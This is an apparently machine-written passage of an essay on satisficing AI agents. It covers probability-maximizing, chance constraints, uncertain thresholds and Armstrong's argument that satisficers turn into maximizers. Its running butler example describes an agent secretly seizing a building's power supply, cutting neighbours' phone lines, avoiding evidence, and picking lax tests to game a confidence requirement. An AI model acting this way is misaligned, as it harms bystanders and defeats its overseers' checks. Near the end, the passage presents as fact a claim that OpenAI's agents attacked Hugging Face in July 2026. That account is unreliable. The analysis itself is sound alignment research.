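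Bostrom claims more generally that attaining certain instrumental values would increase the chances of realizing a wide range of final goals, a thesis Thorstad quotes in order to challenge it. For an agent that maximizes E[I], the chance of realizing its goal is the whole objective, so it will pursue anything that raises that chance.

Seizing resources doesn't always raise the probability of meeting every threshold, however. A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* suggested that a satisficer might avoid trying to take over the world, because the attempt would arouse opposition and could be defeated, while modest requests would be more likely to succeed. If there is a 2% chance that the tenants respond to losing their electricity by disconnecting the butler before the tea is ready, the power-supply plan has only about a 0.98 probability of success, and the spare kettle is better.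 This risk does restrain the butler, but only to the extent that the tenants can interfere. A more capable butler has less to fear from them, and even a weak one has a reason to seize the power supply secretly.

### How much effort one more decimal place is worth

A simple model shows how far this can go. Let c be the effort that the agent puts into a task, and suppose that the probability of success is

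P(success) = 1 − e^(−c).

One unit of effort gives a probability of about 0.63, five units give 0.993 and ten give 0.99995. Each further unit removes about 63% of the remaining risk of failure. At effort c, the gain from a little more effort is proportional to e^(−c), which soon becomes tiny but never reaches zero. An agent that cares only about success therefore uses all the effort available to it.

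Now suppose each unit of effort costs the agent λ units of utility. It then maximizes

1 − e^(−c) − λc.

The derivative is e^(−c) − λ, which is zero when c = ln(1/λ). For λ = 0.01 the agent stops at about 4.6 units of effort, and for λ = 0.0001 at about 9.2. If λ is 1 or more, it makes no effort at all. At the stopping point the remaining probability of failure, e^(−c), equals λ, so whoever sets the penalty per unit of effort also sets the failure rate the agent accepts.

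This is fairly encouraging, because the penalty on effort doesn't have to be high, and a designer who sets it a hundred times too low gets an agent that works only twice as hard. But the result depends on how quickly effort reduces the risk. If the probability of failure is 1/(1 + c), the agent stops at c = 1/√λ − 1, which is 9 for λ = 0.01 and 99 for λ = 0.0001. The same mistake then makes the agent work eleven times as hard.

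Rounding would also stop some programs, because in the usual double-precision format 1 − e^(−c) becomes exactly 1 when c is above about 37, and more effort then brings no measurable gain. But this limit is unreliable, since a program that stores the probability of failure instead can still represent e^(−100) and e^(−101) as different numbers.

### A spending limit and its gaps

The butler's task already includes a limit on cost, but the limit doesn't make the butler weigh each cent against the gain in success probability. Suppose a unit of effort costs 20 cents. Three units cost 60 cents and give a success probability of 0.950, while five cost a dollar and give 0.993. The owner may think the extra 4 percentage points aren't worth 40 cents. The butler still spends the whole dollar, because spending within the limit doesn't lower I.

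If prices are uncertain, the butler will keep a little in reserve, since going over a dollar counts as failure. It does this to make its own success more likely, and if it becomes sure of the prices, it will spend the reserve too.

The butler still gives no weight to harm outside the criteria, so if seizing the power supply is free, that plan passes the cost threshold more easily than buying a second kettle. The designer can rule out this plan by adding a criterion, but the butler then has one more threshold to make sure of meeting. If the new threshold is no complaints from the neighbors, for example, the butler could meet it by being considerate or by cutting their telephone line.

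People have other things to do, so they rarely go to such lengths. Someone who goes home to check the stove misses part of the film, and going home a third time seems absurd. An agent whose only task is making tea gives up nothing by checking again.

Giving the butler several criteria in one task doesn't give it the competing interests that people have. While it is working, time spent on the tea's temperature may leave less for the newspaper and the plants. But once it has apparently made the tea, fetched the paper and watered the plants, all it has left to do is make sure that it really has done all three.

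### What more criteria do

Adding criteria makes it harder to meet them all. If n criteria are independent and the agent meets each with probability p, it meets all of them with probability pⁿ.

| Number of criteria | Joint probability at 0.99 each | Needed on each for a joint 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.970 | 0.9967 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.9990 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.9999 |

An agent that is 99% reliable on each of a hundred criteria meets them all only about 37% of the time. To meet them all 99% of the time, it must cut its failure rate on each criterion from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

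*Multiattribute Preference Analysis with Performance Targets* notes that, in some situations, the conditions on preferences between outcomes with several targets resemble those for series or parallel failures in reliability theory. The goal of meeting every threshold corresponds to a series system, which fails if any one of its parts fails.

If each criterion has its own supply of effort and follows the exponential model, meeting one criterion with probability 0.99 takes about 4.6 units of effort. Meeting a hundred criteria at once with probability 0.99 takes about 9.2 units for each, or 920 in total, which is 200 times as much.

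If each unit of effort subtracts λ from the agent's utility, the agent may do nothing. At λ = 0.01, an agent with one criterion uses 4.6 units of effort. If an agent with a hundred criteria used that much on each, it would lose 460 × 0.01 = 4.6 units of utility for a 37% chance of gaining 1. No other allocation of effort is worthwhile either, so its best choice is to do nothing. At λ = 0.0001, the agent with a hundred criteria uses about 920 units and has a 99% chance of success. A designer who lowers λ to make an inactive agent act could therefore see it go from no effort to a great deal.

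The agent also has more reason to improve the criterion it is least likely to meet. Suppose it meets one of two independent criteria with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.9, so it meets both with probability 0.45. Raising the first probability by 0.1 increases the joint probability to 0.54, while raising the second by 0.1 increases it to 0.50. An agent that maximized the expected number of thresholds met would value the two improvements equally.

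### Failures that coincide

Success on the different criteria is seldom independent, and the separate probabilities then only put bounds on the joint one. If pᵢ is the probability of meeting criterion i,

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all met) ≤ the smallest pᵢ.

The upper bound holds because the agent can't meet all the criteria more often than it meets the hardest one. The lower bound holds because the probability of failing at least one criterion is at most the sum of the probabilities of failing each one.

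If an agent meets each of a hundred criteria with probability 0.99, the probability that it meets all of them can be anything from 0 to 0.99. It is 0 if the agent fails exactly one criterion on each attempt, and 0.99 if all its failures coincide. If the agent meets each criterion with probability 0.9999, the probability that it meets all of them is at least 1 − 100 × 0.0001 = 0.99, however the failures are related.

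One plan can be more likely than another to meet each criterion but less likely to meet both, because the probability of meeting both also depends on how often the failures coincide. For example, plan X meets each of two criteria with probability 0.90, and whenever it fails one, it fails the other, so it meets both with probability 0.90. Plan Y meets each with probability 0.94 but never fails both at once, so it meets both with probability 0.88.

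| Plan | First criterion met | Second criterion met | Both met | Exactly one met | Neither met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Y | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 |

Y is better on each criterion separately, and it meets 1.88 thresholds on average, compared with 1.80 for X. But maximizing E[I] means choosing X. If the criteria are heating and lighting in a hospital ward, the staff might well prefer Y, because at least one of the two always works under Y. The value of I is 0 for a cold ward whether or not the lights are on.

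An agent can therefore raise its joint success probability without becoming more reliable on any criterion. Suppose the heating and the lighting run on separate generators that each fail 6% of the time, but never at the same time. Connecting both systems to one generator raises the probability that both work from 0.88 to 0.94. This also makes that generator much more valuable to the agent, since guarding it now protects both systems.

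Requiring each threshold to be met with probability at least 0.92 would admit only Y, while requiring all of them to be met together with probability at least 0.89 would admit only X. For Markov decision processes with long-run averages, the algorithms that Chatterjee and colleagues present take time that grows polynomially with the number of criteria for a joint probability requirement, but exponentially for separate ones.

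### Probability maximizing in operations research

Operations researchers had turned satisficing into a problem of this kind by the early 1960s. Charnes and Cooper's *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (1963) studies planning problems with random data, in which the probability that a plan violates a constraint must stay within a specified limit. Its E model maximizes an expected value, its V model minimizes a variance, and its P model maximizes the probability of reaching a level that the decision-maker regards as satisfactory. Charnes and Cooper related the P model to Simon's satisficing, but it counts as maximizing here because it selects the plan with the highest probability.

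The "deterministic equivalents" of their title are ordinary optimization problems with no random quantities. For example, suppose the temperature of the tea has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the threshold is 70°C. The probability of reaching 70°C rises with (μ − 70)/σ, the number of standard deviations by which the mean exceeds the threshold. Maximizing the probability is therefore the same as maximizing this ratio, which contains no random quantity.

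| Appliance | Mean | Standard deviation | (μ − 70)/σ | Probability of reaching 70°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New kettle | 75°C | 5°C | 1 | 0.841 |
| Old kettle | 73°C | 1°C | 3 | 0.999 |
| Microwave | 68°C | 1°C | −2 | 0.023 |
| Camping stove | 65°C | 10°C | −0.5 | 0.309 |

The E model chooses the new kettle because its tea is hotter on average, while the P model chooses the old one because it is more dependable. If both kettles are broken, the P model chooses the camping stove over the microwave, even though the stove's tea is cooler on average and varies far more in temperature. The microwave almost always makes tea at about 68°C, which just misses the threshold and so counts as a complete failure in the P model.

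An agent that maximizes its probability of success is careful when it expects to succeed and reckless when it expects to fail. The recklessness is easy to overlook if a threshold seems like a modest goal. But if a butler's tea is going to be two degrees too cool, trying something that might set fire to the kitchen can't reduce the butler's probability of success.

Later researchers have looked for measures that generalize the P model. Lam, Ng and colleagues (2013), in *Multiple Objectives Satisficing Under Uncertainty*, define a class of functions that measure how well a set of objectives collectively meets its targets. The joint success probability is one member of the class, and others apply when the planner doesn't fully know the probability distributions. Planners usually don't, probably, since few people could say whether a plan succeeds 99.5% or 99.9% of the time. An agent that ranks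 plans by such small differences may choose the plan whose chances it has overestimated most.

*Satisficing Models Under Uncertainty* develops a framework that includes both the P model and robust optimization as special cases. For linear problems, it gives a model that is easier to solve and whose objective is a lower bound on the probability that the P model maximizes. These methods share the word "satisficing" with Simon's rule, but they all look for the highest value of some measure of success, while Simon's rule stops at the first option that is good enough.

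### Thresholds that the agent does not know

Sometimes the agent doesn't know what counts as good enough. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, point out that government contractors frequently have exact specifications to meet, while most commercial firms have to guess what their customers require. An uncertain threshold is a random quantity T, and an outcome x succeeds with probability

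U(x) = P(T ≤ x).

Suppose the butler knows only that its owner's minimum temperature is between 60°C and 80°C, with every value equally likely. Tea at 70°C then meets the minimum with probability 0.5, tea at 75°C with probability 0.75, and tea at 80°C or above with probability 1. The utility now rises steadily from 60°C to 80°C instead of jumping at 70°C. It is still flat above 80°C, because the butler is certain that the threshold is no higher.

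If the threshold could be any number, the flat region disappears. Suppose an agent has to make "enough" paperclips and assigns probability e^(−x/m) to x paperclips not being enough, where m is the average threshold. Then U(x) = 1 − e^(−x/m), the same curve as in the model of effort. Even if this agent knows for certain how many paperclips it has made, it always gains by making more.

Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, prove that one can also go in the opposite direction and turn a utility into a threshold. They begin with an ordinary expected-utility maximizer who chooses between monetary lotteries:

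1. Suppose the utility U never falls as the amount of money rises, is not constant, is continuous and is bounded. Rescale it to run from 0 for the worst amount to 1 for the best, which changes none of the choices.
2. U now has all the properties of a cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that a random quantity is at most x. So there is a random threshold V with P(V ≤ x) = U(x), and one can take V to be independent of the lotteries.
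3. The expected utility of a lottery X is the average of P(V ≤ x) over the results that X may have. That average is P(X ≥ V), the probability that the lottery meets the threshold.

Any such maximizer is therefore maximizing the probability of meeting an uncertain threshold. For example, suppose an agent's utility is the number of paperclips it makes, and it can make at most a million. After rescaling, U(x) = x/1,000,000. An agent that wants to meet a single threshold, and thinks it equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and a million, has the same utility, because x paperclips meet the threshold with probability x/1,000,000. The two agents make the same choices, although the first sounds like a paperclip maximizer and the second like an agent trying to do enough. Whether an agent with a threshold ever has enough depends on where it thinks the threshold might lie.

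Bordley and LiCalzi extend the result to Leonard Savage's axioms, a standard foundation for expected utility when agents supply their own probabilities. They conclude that no one can tell whether someone who obeys the axioms is maximizing expected utility or the probability of meeting an uncertain target. They see this mainly as a practical advantage, because people find targets easier to think about than utilities. A manager who can't say how much utility a 10% profit has may be able to say how likely it is to be acceptable.

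The equivalence doesn't show that anyone has a threshold in mind. Castagnoli and Li Calzi offer three interpretations of V: what the agent would get by staying out of the decision, a threshold the agent knows only imperfectly, or a standard of what the agent can fairly expect. None of these completely convinces them, though they find them more illuminating than the usual intuitions about utility.

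The threshold also has to be independent of the lotteries. Suppose half of all days are cold, and the owner wants tea of at least 80°C on cold days and at least 70°C on warm days. One kettle gives 80°C on cold days and 70°C on warm days, so it always succeeds. Another does the reverse, so it succeeds half the time. Both produce 70°C and 80°C equally often, so any utility that depends only on the tea's temperature gives them the same expected value. Castagnoli and LiCalzi (2006) later characterized standard expected utility as the case in which the benchmark is independent of the options.

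Bordley and LiCalzi's own example is a stock portfolio whose return has to keep up with inflation. They suggest setting a separate target for each state of the world or changing the units. If both the return and the target are measured in real terms, the connection with inflation may disappear. In the tea example, the butler could measure how far the temperature is above or below what the owner wants that day.

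A change of units also handles some targets that adapt to the options. Suppose the butler starts with a threshold of 70°C and moves it halfway toward whatever temperature a plan offers. Tea at 80°C raises the threshold to 75°C and still passes, while tea at 60°C lowers it to 65°C and still fails. Bordley and LiCalzi show that as long as the threshold moves only part of the way, the tea passes or fails just as it would against the original threshold.

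### Several uncertain thresholds

With several criteria, an outcome x = (x₁, …, xₙ) meets all the uncertain thresholds with probability

U(x) = P(T₁ ≤ x₁, …, Tₙ ≤ xₙ).

If the thresholds are independent, the probability of meeting every one is the product of the separate probabilities. Bordley and LiCalzi connect this form with the reliability of a system of independent components.

Suppose the owner's minimum temperature is again equally likely to be anywhere between 60°C and 80°C, and the longest acceptable wait anywhere between 5 and 15 minutes. The old thresholds of 70°C and ten minutes are the midpoints of these ranges. The cost limit is still $1, which plans A, B, C and D all meet.

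| Plan | Result | Hot enough | Soon enough | Both, if the thresholds are independent | Both, if they become stricter together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75°C, 8 min | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.525 | 0.70 |
| B | 90°C, 3 min | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 72°C, 9 min | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| D | 69°C, 5 min | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

With fixed thresholds, C passed and D failed. When the thresholds are uncertain and independent, D is better than C because its speed makes up for being three degrees cooler. The conjunctive aspiration still allows no trade-offs for any particular pair of thresholds. But an agent that doesn't know the thresholds has to weigh the risk of missing one against the risk of missing the other, so it trades degrees for minutes at some rate.

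The last column assumes that an owner who is demanding about temperature is equally demanding about time. The probability of meeting both thresholds is then the smaller of the two separate probabilities, and C is again better than D. Tsetlin and Winkler (2007), in *Decision Making with Multiattribute Performance Targets*, study this kind of dependence. In one example, a company's new product has to match the best competing products on cost, quality and features, and its performance and theirs are both uncertain. They show that it is important to account for dependence, and work out when more of it helps and when it hurts.

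With a single criterion, maximizing any bounded, nondecreasing utility is equivalent to maximizing the probability of meeting an uncertain threshold. Tsetlin and Winkler (2006), in *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility*, show that this doesn't extend to several criteria. Some bounded, nondecreasing utilities can't be written as a joint cumulative distribution function, or even as a target-oriented utility, a looser form that depends only on which targets an outcome meets. Both forms work for certain well-known classes of utility. *Attribute Dominance Utility* describes one class that behaves like joint distribution functions and uses it to build many other utilities.

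Suppose the owner will accept either tea or coffee, so the utility is 1 if at least one drink is ready and 0 if neither is. This utility cannot be a joint distribution function of the two thresholds. If it were, having only tea would guarantee that both thresholds were met, and so would having only coffee. Both thresholds would then have to be zero, so having neither drink would also meet them, but the utility of having neither is 0. The utility is still target-oriented, because success depends only on which drinks are ready.

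Castagnoli and Li Calzi had found the same division. With one criterion, the probability of meeting the benchmark and the probability of falling below it add up to 1. With several, a lottery may meet the benchmark on some criteria and fall short on others, so there are two natural indices. The upper index is the probability of meeting the benchmark on every criterion, which is the joint success probability. The lower index is the probability of meeting it on at least one, which describes the owner who will take either drink.

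Two criteria can be complements at low levels and substitutes at high levels. Suppose a picnic is worthless without at least one loaf and one cheese. With one of each it has utility 0.5, a second loaf or a second cheese raises this to 1, and a second of both adds nothing more. The first loaf and the first cheese are useful only together, while the second loaf and the second cheese can replace each other. A utility with one target per criterion can't represent this. If meeting both targets is worth more than the sum of the gains from meeting each one alone, the criteria are complements at every level, and if it is worth less, they are substitutes at every level. Describing the picnic would require several targets for bread, several for cheese, and a rule for which combinations are good enough.

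## Stopping at a required probability of success

An agent that maximizes its joint success probability can nearly always gain by trying harder, so the obvious repair is to tell it how much probability is enough. Let A be the event that the outcome meets every threshold. The agent then accepts any plan with

P(A) ≥ p,

where p is the required probability. This is a chance constraint of the kind that Charnes and Cooper studied, and Heitzig's original tea task contains one, with p = 0.95.

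### What the requirement removes and what it leaves

The most modest of the butler's four plans for the tea, boiling the kettle once, succeeds with probability 0.95, and the most extreme, seizing the building's power supply, succeeds with probability 0.9999. If the required probability p is 0.95, the butler gains nothing by seizing the power supply instead, so it can boil the kettle once and stop.

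An agent that accepts any plan with at least a 0.95 probability of success can choose a modest plan, but it can also seize the power supply if that plan has a 0.9999 probability of success. *Mild optimization*, a LessWrong page about AI that doesn't try too hard, makes this point with a machine whose task is to paint one car pink. The 0.95 threshold allows a modest plan but doesn't exclude one with a 0.99999999 probability of success. The tie-breaking rule determines which of these plans the machine chooses.

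Bostrom considered this repair too, according to a discussion of *Superintelligence* on the website IEET. He replied that nothing guarantees that an AI would reach a 95% probability of success in a way that people would find natural. The reviewer did not know what to make of this reply. Bostrom is right that the requirement permits bizarre plans, but the reply is hard to assess because whether an agent would choose such a plan depends on how it searches.

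If a cautious owner raises p to 0.999, seizing the power supply becomes the only acceptable plan. Arbital's *Other-izing* points out a drawback of a lower p. An agent whose plan is better than required may mix in a small chance of a useless one, which a maximizer would never do. If p is 0.95, a butler that succeeds 99% of the time with a thermometer could deliberately serve cold tea one time in 25 and still meet the requirement, since 0.99 × 0.96 = 0.9504.

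### Doubt about the probability itself

An agent can never be certain that the tea is hot, and it may be equally unsure that its chance of success is really 0.95. Suppose the butler thinks there is a 90% chance that the kettle is sound, in which case the plan works 98% of the time, and a 10% chance that it is worn, in which case the plan works 78% of the time. Its overall probability of success is

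0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.78 = 0.96.

The plan passes, even though the butler is only 90% sure that the kettle's true success rate is above 0.95. A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to every possibility it considers, so its overall probability that the plan will succeed already includes its doubts about the kettle, its sensors and its own arithmetic.

A commenter on Armstrong's 2017 post *Agents that don't become maximisers* worried that an agent with a target range would acquire ever more intelligence and resources to raise its confidence from 99.9% to 99.999%. The reply was that the agent's estimate would already include any remaining doubt, which might lower a 90% chance of success to 89%. If 89% is enough, the agent doesn't need to remove any more doubt.

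A designer can still create a regress by requiring confidence about confidence. If the butler must be 99% sure that the success rate is at least 0.95, the plan fails this requirement, and the butler has to inspect the kettle. The designer could then ask how sure the butler must be of the 99%. The simple requirement P(A) ≥ p avoids the regress by using only the overall probability.

But that probability changes when evidence arrives. If the butler inspects the kettle, its estimate will rise to 0.98 nine times in ten and fall to 0.78 otherwise. The average is still 0.96, but the plan it has already accepted now has a 10% chance of falling below the required level. The inspection is useful if there is time to fetch another kettle, and most owners would want the butler to do it.

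### Refusing to look

Now suppose the designer requires the butler to keep its estimate above 0.95 at all times. Leaving the kettle alone keeps the estimate at 0.96 and guarantees compliance, while inspecting the kettle brings a 10% risk of breaking the rule, so the butler does better not to look. A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* raised this objection. An agent that must never let its expected utility fall below a threshold could blind itself or turn itself off once it reached that threshold, because it would then receive no new information.

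An agent whose estimate is too low can choose its evidence instead. It can't expect a test to raise its estimate on average, but it can choose one that usually raises it a little and occasionally lowers it a lot. Suppose the butler's estimate that the tea is hot is 0.90 and it needs 0.95. A perfect test raises the estimate to 1 with probability 0.90. A lax test that passes all hot tea and 47% of tea that isn't hot has a pass probability of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.47 = 0.947, and a pass raises the estimate to 0.9/0.947, or just over 0.95. The butler is therefore more likely to satisfy the rule with the lax test, although the tea is no more likely to be hot.

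The discussion of *Agents that don't become maximisers* includes a similar case, in which an agent wants its belief in a claim to be between 0.4 and 0.6. If a video would settle whether the claim is true, the agent should avoid watching it. If its belief is at 0.3, it could have someone who understands little watch the video and describe it vaguely, which might give it a better chance of ending up in the range.

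Operations researchers have encountered a related problem. Blau's *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (1974) gives an example of a chance-constrained problem in which information has a negative expected value, and perfect information is worth even less than a sample.

Information can have negative value when the butler must make tea with a 0.95 probability of success as cheaply as possible. The kettle costs 10 cents per use and works on 95% of days, while a gas stove costs 60 cents and always works. Without further information, the butler uses the kettle. If it learns each morning whether the kettle will work, it must use the stove on the 5% of days when the kettle would fail to meet the requirement. The average cost rises to 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 60 = 12.5 cents. Measured by cost alone, the information is worth −2.5 cents, although the butler now succeeds every day.

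The loss disappears if the requirement applies to the butler's whole policy, judged before it hears the morning's news. The butler may then ignore the news, or it may use the kettle on good days and make no tea on bad ones. The second policy still succeeds 95% of the time and costs only 9.5 cents on average. The news now saves half a cent because the butler knows when to give up. An owner who expected the butler to try every day might prefer one that must meet the requirement after hearing the news, even though the information harms it.

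In 1985, Jagannathan tried to remove the anomaly by replacing the constraint with a utility function. *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming"* argues that the resulting problem is not equivalent to the original, so the fact that information behaves normally in the new problem doesn't refute Blau's example. *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* uses one of Jagannathan's own numerical examples to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information under chance constraints.

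*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) studies agents that consider a set of probability distributions and judge each policy by its lowest expected value in the set. Free information can have negative value for such an agent if it has to act on what it learns. The usual argument that information can't hurt assumes that the agent can ignore it, but a butler that must keep its estimated probability of success above 0.95 isn't free to do so.

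### Armstrong's argument, step by step

Even if the estimate never changes, a satisficer might turn into a maximizer or build one. Armstrong's 2011 argument for this follows. For a butler with several thresholds, U is the indicator utility I, and the target t is the required probability p.

1. A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility E[U] is at least t.
2. A maximizer of U in the same position would achieve at least as high an E[U], because it always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, and the satisficer sometimes doesn't.
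3. If the satisficer has a strategy that reaches t, it can therefore also reach t by turning itself into a maximizer, which will carry out that strategy or a better one.
4. If the strategy is complicated and the agent can easily rewrite itself, becoming a maximizer is the easier way to reach t.
5. Unless the designers manage to ban every variant of this trick, they should assume that satisficers are as likely as maximizers to be dangerous.

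Armstrong allows one exception to step 2, when other agents punish an agent specifically for being a maximizer. Another exception is when the maximizer has limited computing power. If the butler has ten minutes to make tea and spends twelve comparing kettles, a satisficer would have done better.

Apart from such cases, step 3 follows, but it shows only that the satisficer is permitted to become a maximizer. *Agents that don't become maximisers* explains why with inequalities. If policy x has a higher expected utility than policy y, a maximizer must choose x. The satisficer's score is 1 at or above the threshold and 0 below it, so x scores at least as high as y but not necessarily higher. Choosing x is therefore always compatible with satisficing, but the satisficer has no reason to prefer it when both policies meet the threshold.

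In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky calls a satisficer reflectively consistent, because it will approve of building another satisficer, but not reflectively stable, because it may also approve of building a maximizer. An agent that cares only about paperclips is stable in this respect, since it will only build other agents that care about paperclips.

Step 4 uses ease to infer that a satisficer will prefer a change it merely permits, but ease isn't one of the satisficer's thresholds. Ease matters if the agent breaks ties by effort, which is a fairly natural rule for a designer to choose. An agent that takes the first adequate plan it finds may boil the kettle without considering its own source code. One commenter asked why a satisficer that expected to reach its target wouldn't stay as it was. The reply was that it might not reach the target as a satisficer but would as a maximizer. This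 is a good answer for agents that would otherwise fall short, but the others still have no reason to change. Step 5 therefore needs another premise about how often satisficers choose to become maximizers.

Another commenter pointed out that an agent prevented from rewriting itself could still build a separate maximizer, or a self-copying paperclip machine that is not a maximizer but is still extremely dangerous. If the butler builds a helper to fetch hot water, the helper might keep fetching it after the tea is ready. *Mild optimization* adds that an agent can optimize more in much smaller ways, such as by choosing the highest-ranked candidate at one step of its reasoning, which is as easy as choosing a random high-ranked one.

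In February 2026, Jemal Young asked on LessWrong how AI models could come to have open-ended goals. Young doubts that agents will become maximizers to reduce their uncertainty, and sees no empirical support for the idea so far, because current models satisfice and don't try to become as certain as possible of success. A commenter objected that Young was assuming a system could know for certain it had reached its goal, and added that many training objectives, such as being helpful, have no natural end. Young answered that models trained to be helpful stop "just fine", but agreed that maximizing user engagement has no natural stopping point.

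In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and some of them accepted "permadeath" to get the job done. Young later cited this as a sign that models can care more about a goal than about surviving. The attack shows how far agents may go to finish a task, which is different from trying to make sure that an apparently finished task is really done. Young's observation about models that stop is useful evidence about the habits that training produces, but it doesn't tell us much about Armstrong's satisficer, which explicitly compares expected utilities with a threshold and can rewrite itself.

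### A case where the satisficer has to change

BruceyB, a commenter on Armstrong's post, constructed a case in which becoming a maximizer is the only way to meet the target. Sally the Satisficer needs an expected 9 paperclips and appears on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, but she gets 10 if she turns them down.

Sally knows that if she wins, she will accept the 9, because 9 is enough. Her expected number of paperclips is therefore 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5, which is too low. A maximizer would wait for the 10 and expect 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9. So Sally should rewrite herself as a maximizer before the toss.

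The same thing can happen with a required probability of joint success. Suppose this probability, p, is 0.9, and a coin toss decides whether the butler makes tea in the garden or the kitchen. In the garden, its only plan meets all the thresholds with probability 0.85. In the kitchen, the first plan it finds meets them all with probability 0.90, and if it kept looking it could find one that does so with probability 0.97.

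| What the butler does in the kitchen | Garden | Kitchen | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the first plan that passes | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.875 |
| Picks at random from the plans that pass | 0.85 | 0.935 | 0.8925 |
| Takes the plan most likely to succeed | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.91 |

Only the last row reaches 0.9. Once the butler is in the kitchen, a plan with a 0.90 probability of success meets the requirement, so the butler has no reason to reject it. But before the toss, it can foresee that accepting this plan would leave its overall probability of success at 0.875.

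Sally applies the same test before and after the toss, since a certain 9 has an expected value of 9. One reader objected that she seems to become a different kind of agent afterwards, but only her situation changes. The example does depend on her tie-breaking rule. If she always took the larger of two satisfactory prizes, she would already wait for the 10.

*Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems* (Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues, 2010) describes the general version of this conflict. A plan is dynamically consistent if it is still optimal when the decision-maker solves the problem again at each later stage. Ordinary problems of minimizing an expected cost have this property if decisions depend on the current state. They lose it when a requirement on the probability of some final result is added, because that probability also depends on events that could have happened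 but didn't, which the current state doesn't record.

### Choosing the whole policy in advance

Sally can avoid rewriting herself if she chooses a complete policy before the toss and then follows it. The policy "If I win, refuse the 9" meets her target. Several people in the discussion noted that an agent using updateless decision theory, which chooses policies as if it had not yet received any information, would do this anyway. Armstrong concluded that such a satisficer would already behave as a maximizer in many situations.

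How much maximizing remains depends on how demanding the target is. In the coin case, the butler's kitchen plan must succeed with a probability of at least 2p − 0.85.

| Required probability p | Needed in the kitchen | Kitchen plans that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 0.89 | both |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | only the one at 0.97 |
| 0.91 | 0.97 | only the one at 0.97 |
| 0.92 | 0.99 | neither |

At p = 0.91, only the best policy is good enough. Sally's target is equally demanding, since 9 paperclips is the most she can expect. At p = 0.90, the butler has a little freedom, and could use the better kitchen plan just five times in seven and still meet the requirement.

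With more situations, the butler may need to maximize in only a few of them. Suppose there are three kitchens and one garden, all equally likely, and each kitchen has plans with success probabilities of 0.90 and 0.97. With 0.85 in the garden, taking 0.90 in every kitchen gives 0.8875 overall, which is too low, but taking 0.97 in just one kitchen gives (0.85 + 0.97 + 0.90 + 0.90)/4 = 0.905. A maximizer would take 0.97 in all three. As one commenter pointed out, when several policies are above the threshold, the satisficer can still choose among them by its original tie-breaking rule, so it isn't equivalent to a maximizer.

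Planning everything in advance can be very hard. Armstrong suggested that a satisficer with limited computing power might rewrite itself as a maximizer as a precaution if it wasn't sure it could work out the right policy beforehand.

*Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara, 2022) offers another solution. The decision-maker treats the level of the constraint as part of the current state and adjusts it as events unfold, so that its expected value stays the same. In the coin case, the requirement becomes 0.85 in the garden and 0.95 in the kitchen, which average 0.90. A butler that enters the kitchen with a requirement of 0.95 rejects the plan with a 0.90 probability of success, without having to become a maximizer or remember the coin toss.

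The method works for independent random events with finitely many possible values, and the agent still has to calculate how to divide the requirement among the branches. But the agent can solve BruceyB's problem by keeping better records, which is a much smaller change than adopting a new goal.

### Ranges that a maximizer would overshoot

If a requirement has an upper limit as well as a lower one, becoming a maximizer can violate it. A later commenter on Armstrong's 2011 post proposed an agent that wants its expected number of paperclips to be between 8 and 11. A paperclip maximizer would make far more than 11, so the agent would rather remain a satisficer. Armstrong dismissed this as a maximizer with a bounded utility function, but his 2017 post is about the same kind of agent.

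*Agents that don't become maximisers* gives an example of how strangely such an agent can behave. Three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10, and the agent wants an expected value between 4 and 6. One action will disappear at random, and the agent must decide in advance what to choose from each remaining pair. It has eight fixed policies. Six are transitive, meaning they follow some ranking of the three actions, and their averages are 1.67, 3.33, 3.33, 6.67, 6.67 and 8.33, all outside the range. The other two average 5 but are circular. One chooses 0 over 5, 5 over 10 and 10 over 0, and the other makes the opposite choice from each pair.

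This agent doesn't need to rewrite itself, because it can wait to see which action disappears. It then takes the action worth 5 if that is still available, and otherwise chooses at random between the actions worth 0 and 10. But if the actions are worth 0, 4 and 11 and the one worth 11 disappears, the agent can't get an expected value above 4, even by choosing at random. It would then prefer to have committed itself in advance. So an upper limit can remove the reason to become a maximizer but leave other reasons for self-modification.

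Requiring the probability to fall within a range also fails to exclude extreme plans, as Armstrong acknowledged. If the butler's joint success probability has to be between 0.95 and 0.99, seizing the power supply is ruled out because its success probability is 0.9999. But the butler can seize it with probability 0.97 and otherwise do nothing, which gives an overall success probability of about 0.970. It can also build a maximizer and switch it on with probability 0.97.

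A commenter suggested setting a range for the variance as well as for the expected value. This could help with paperclips, but it can't distinguish between plans with the same joint probability of success. The indicator utility is always 0 or 1, so its variance is P(A) × (1 − P(A)), which depends only on that probability. A butler that boils an unreliable kettle and one that usually seizes the power supply can therefore have the same expected value and variance.

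Putting the upper limit on the outcome instead, such as by requiring tea to be between 70°C and 80°C, rules out a maximizer of temperature but not a maximizer of the probability of hitting that range. Bostrom's objection about lingering doubt still applies to the range of 800,000 to 1.5 million paperclips mentioned in the IEET discussion.

### More thresholds

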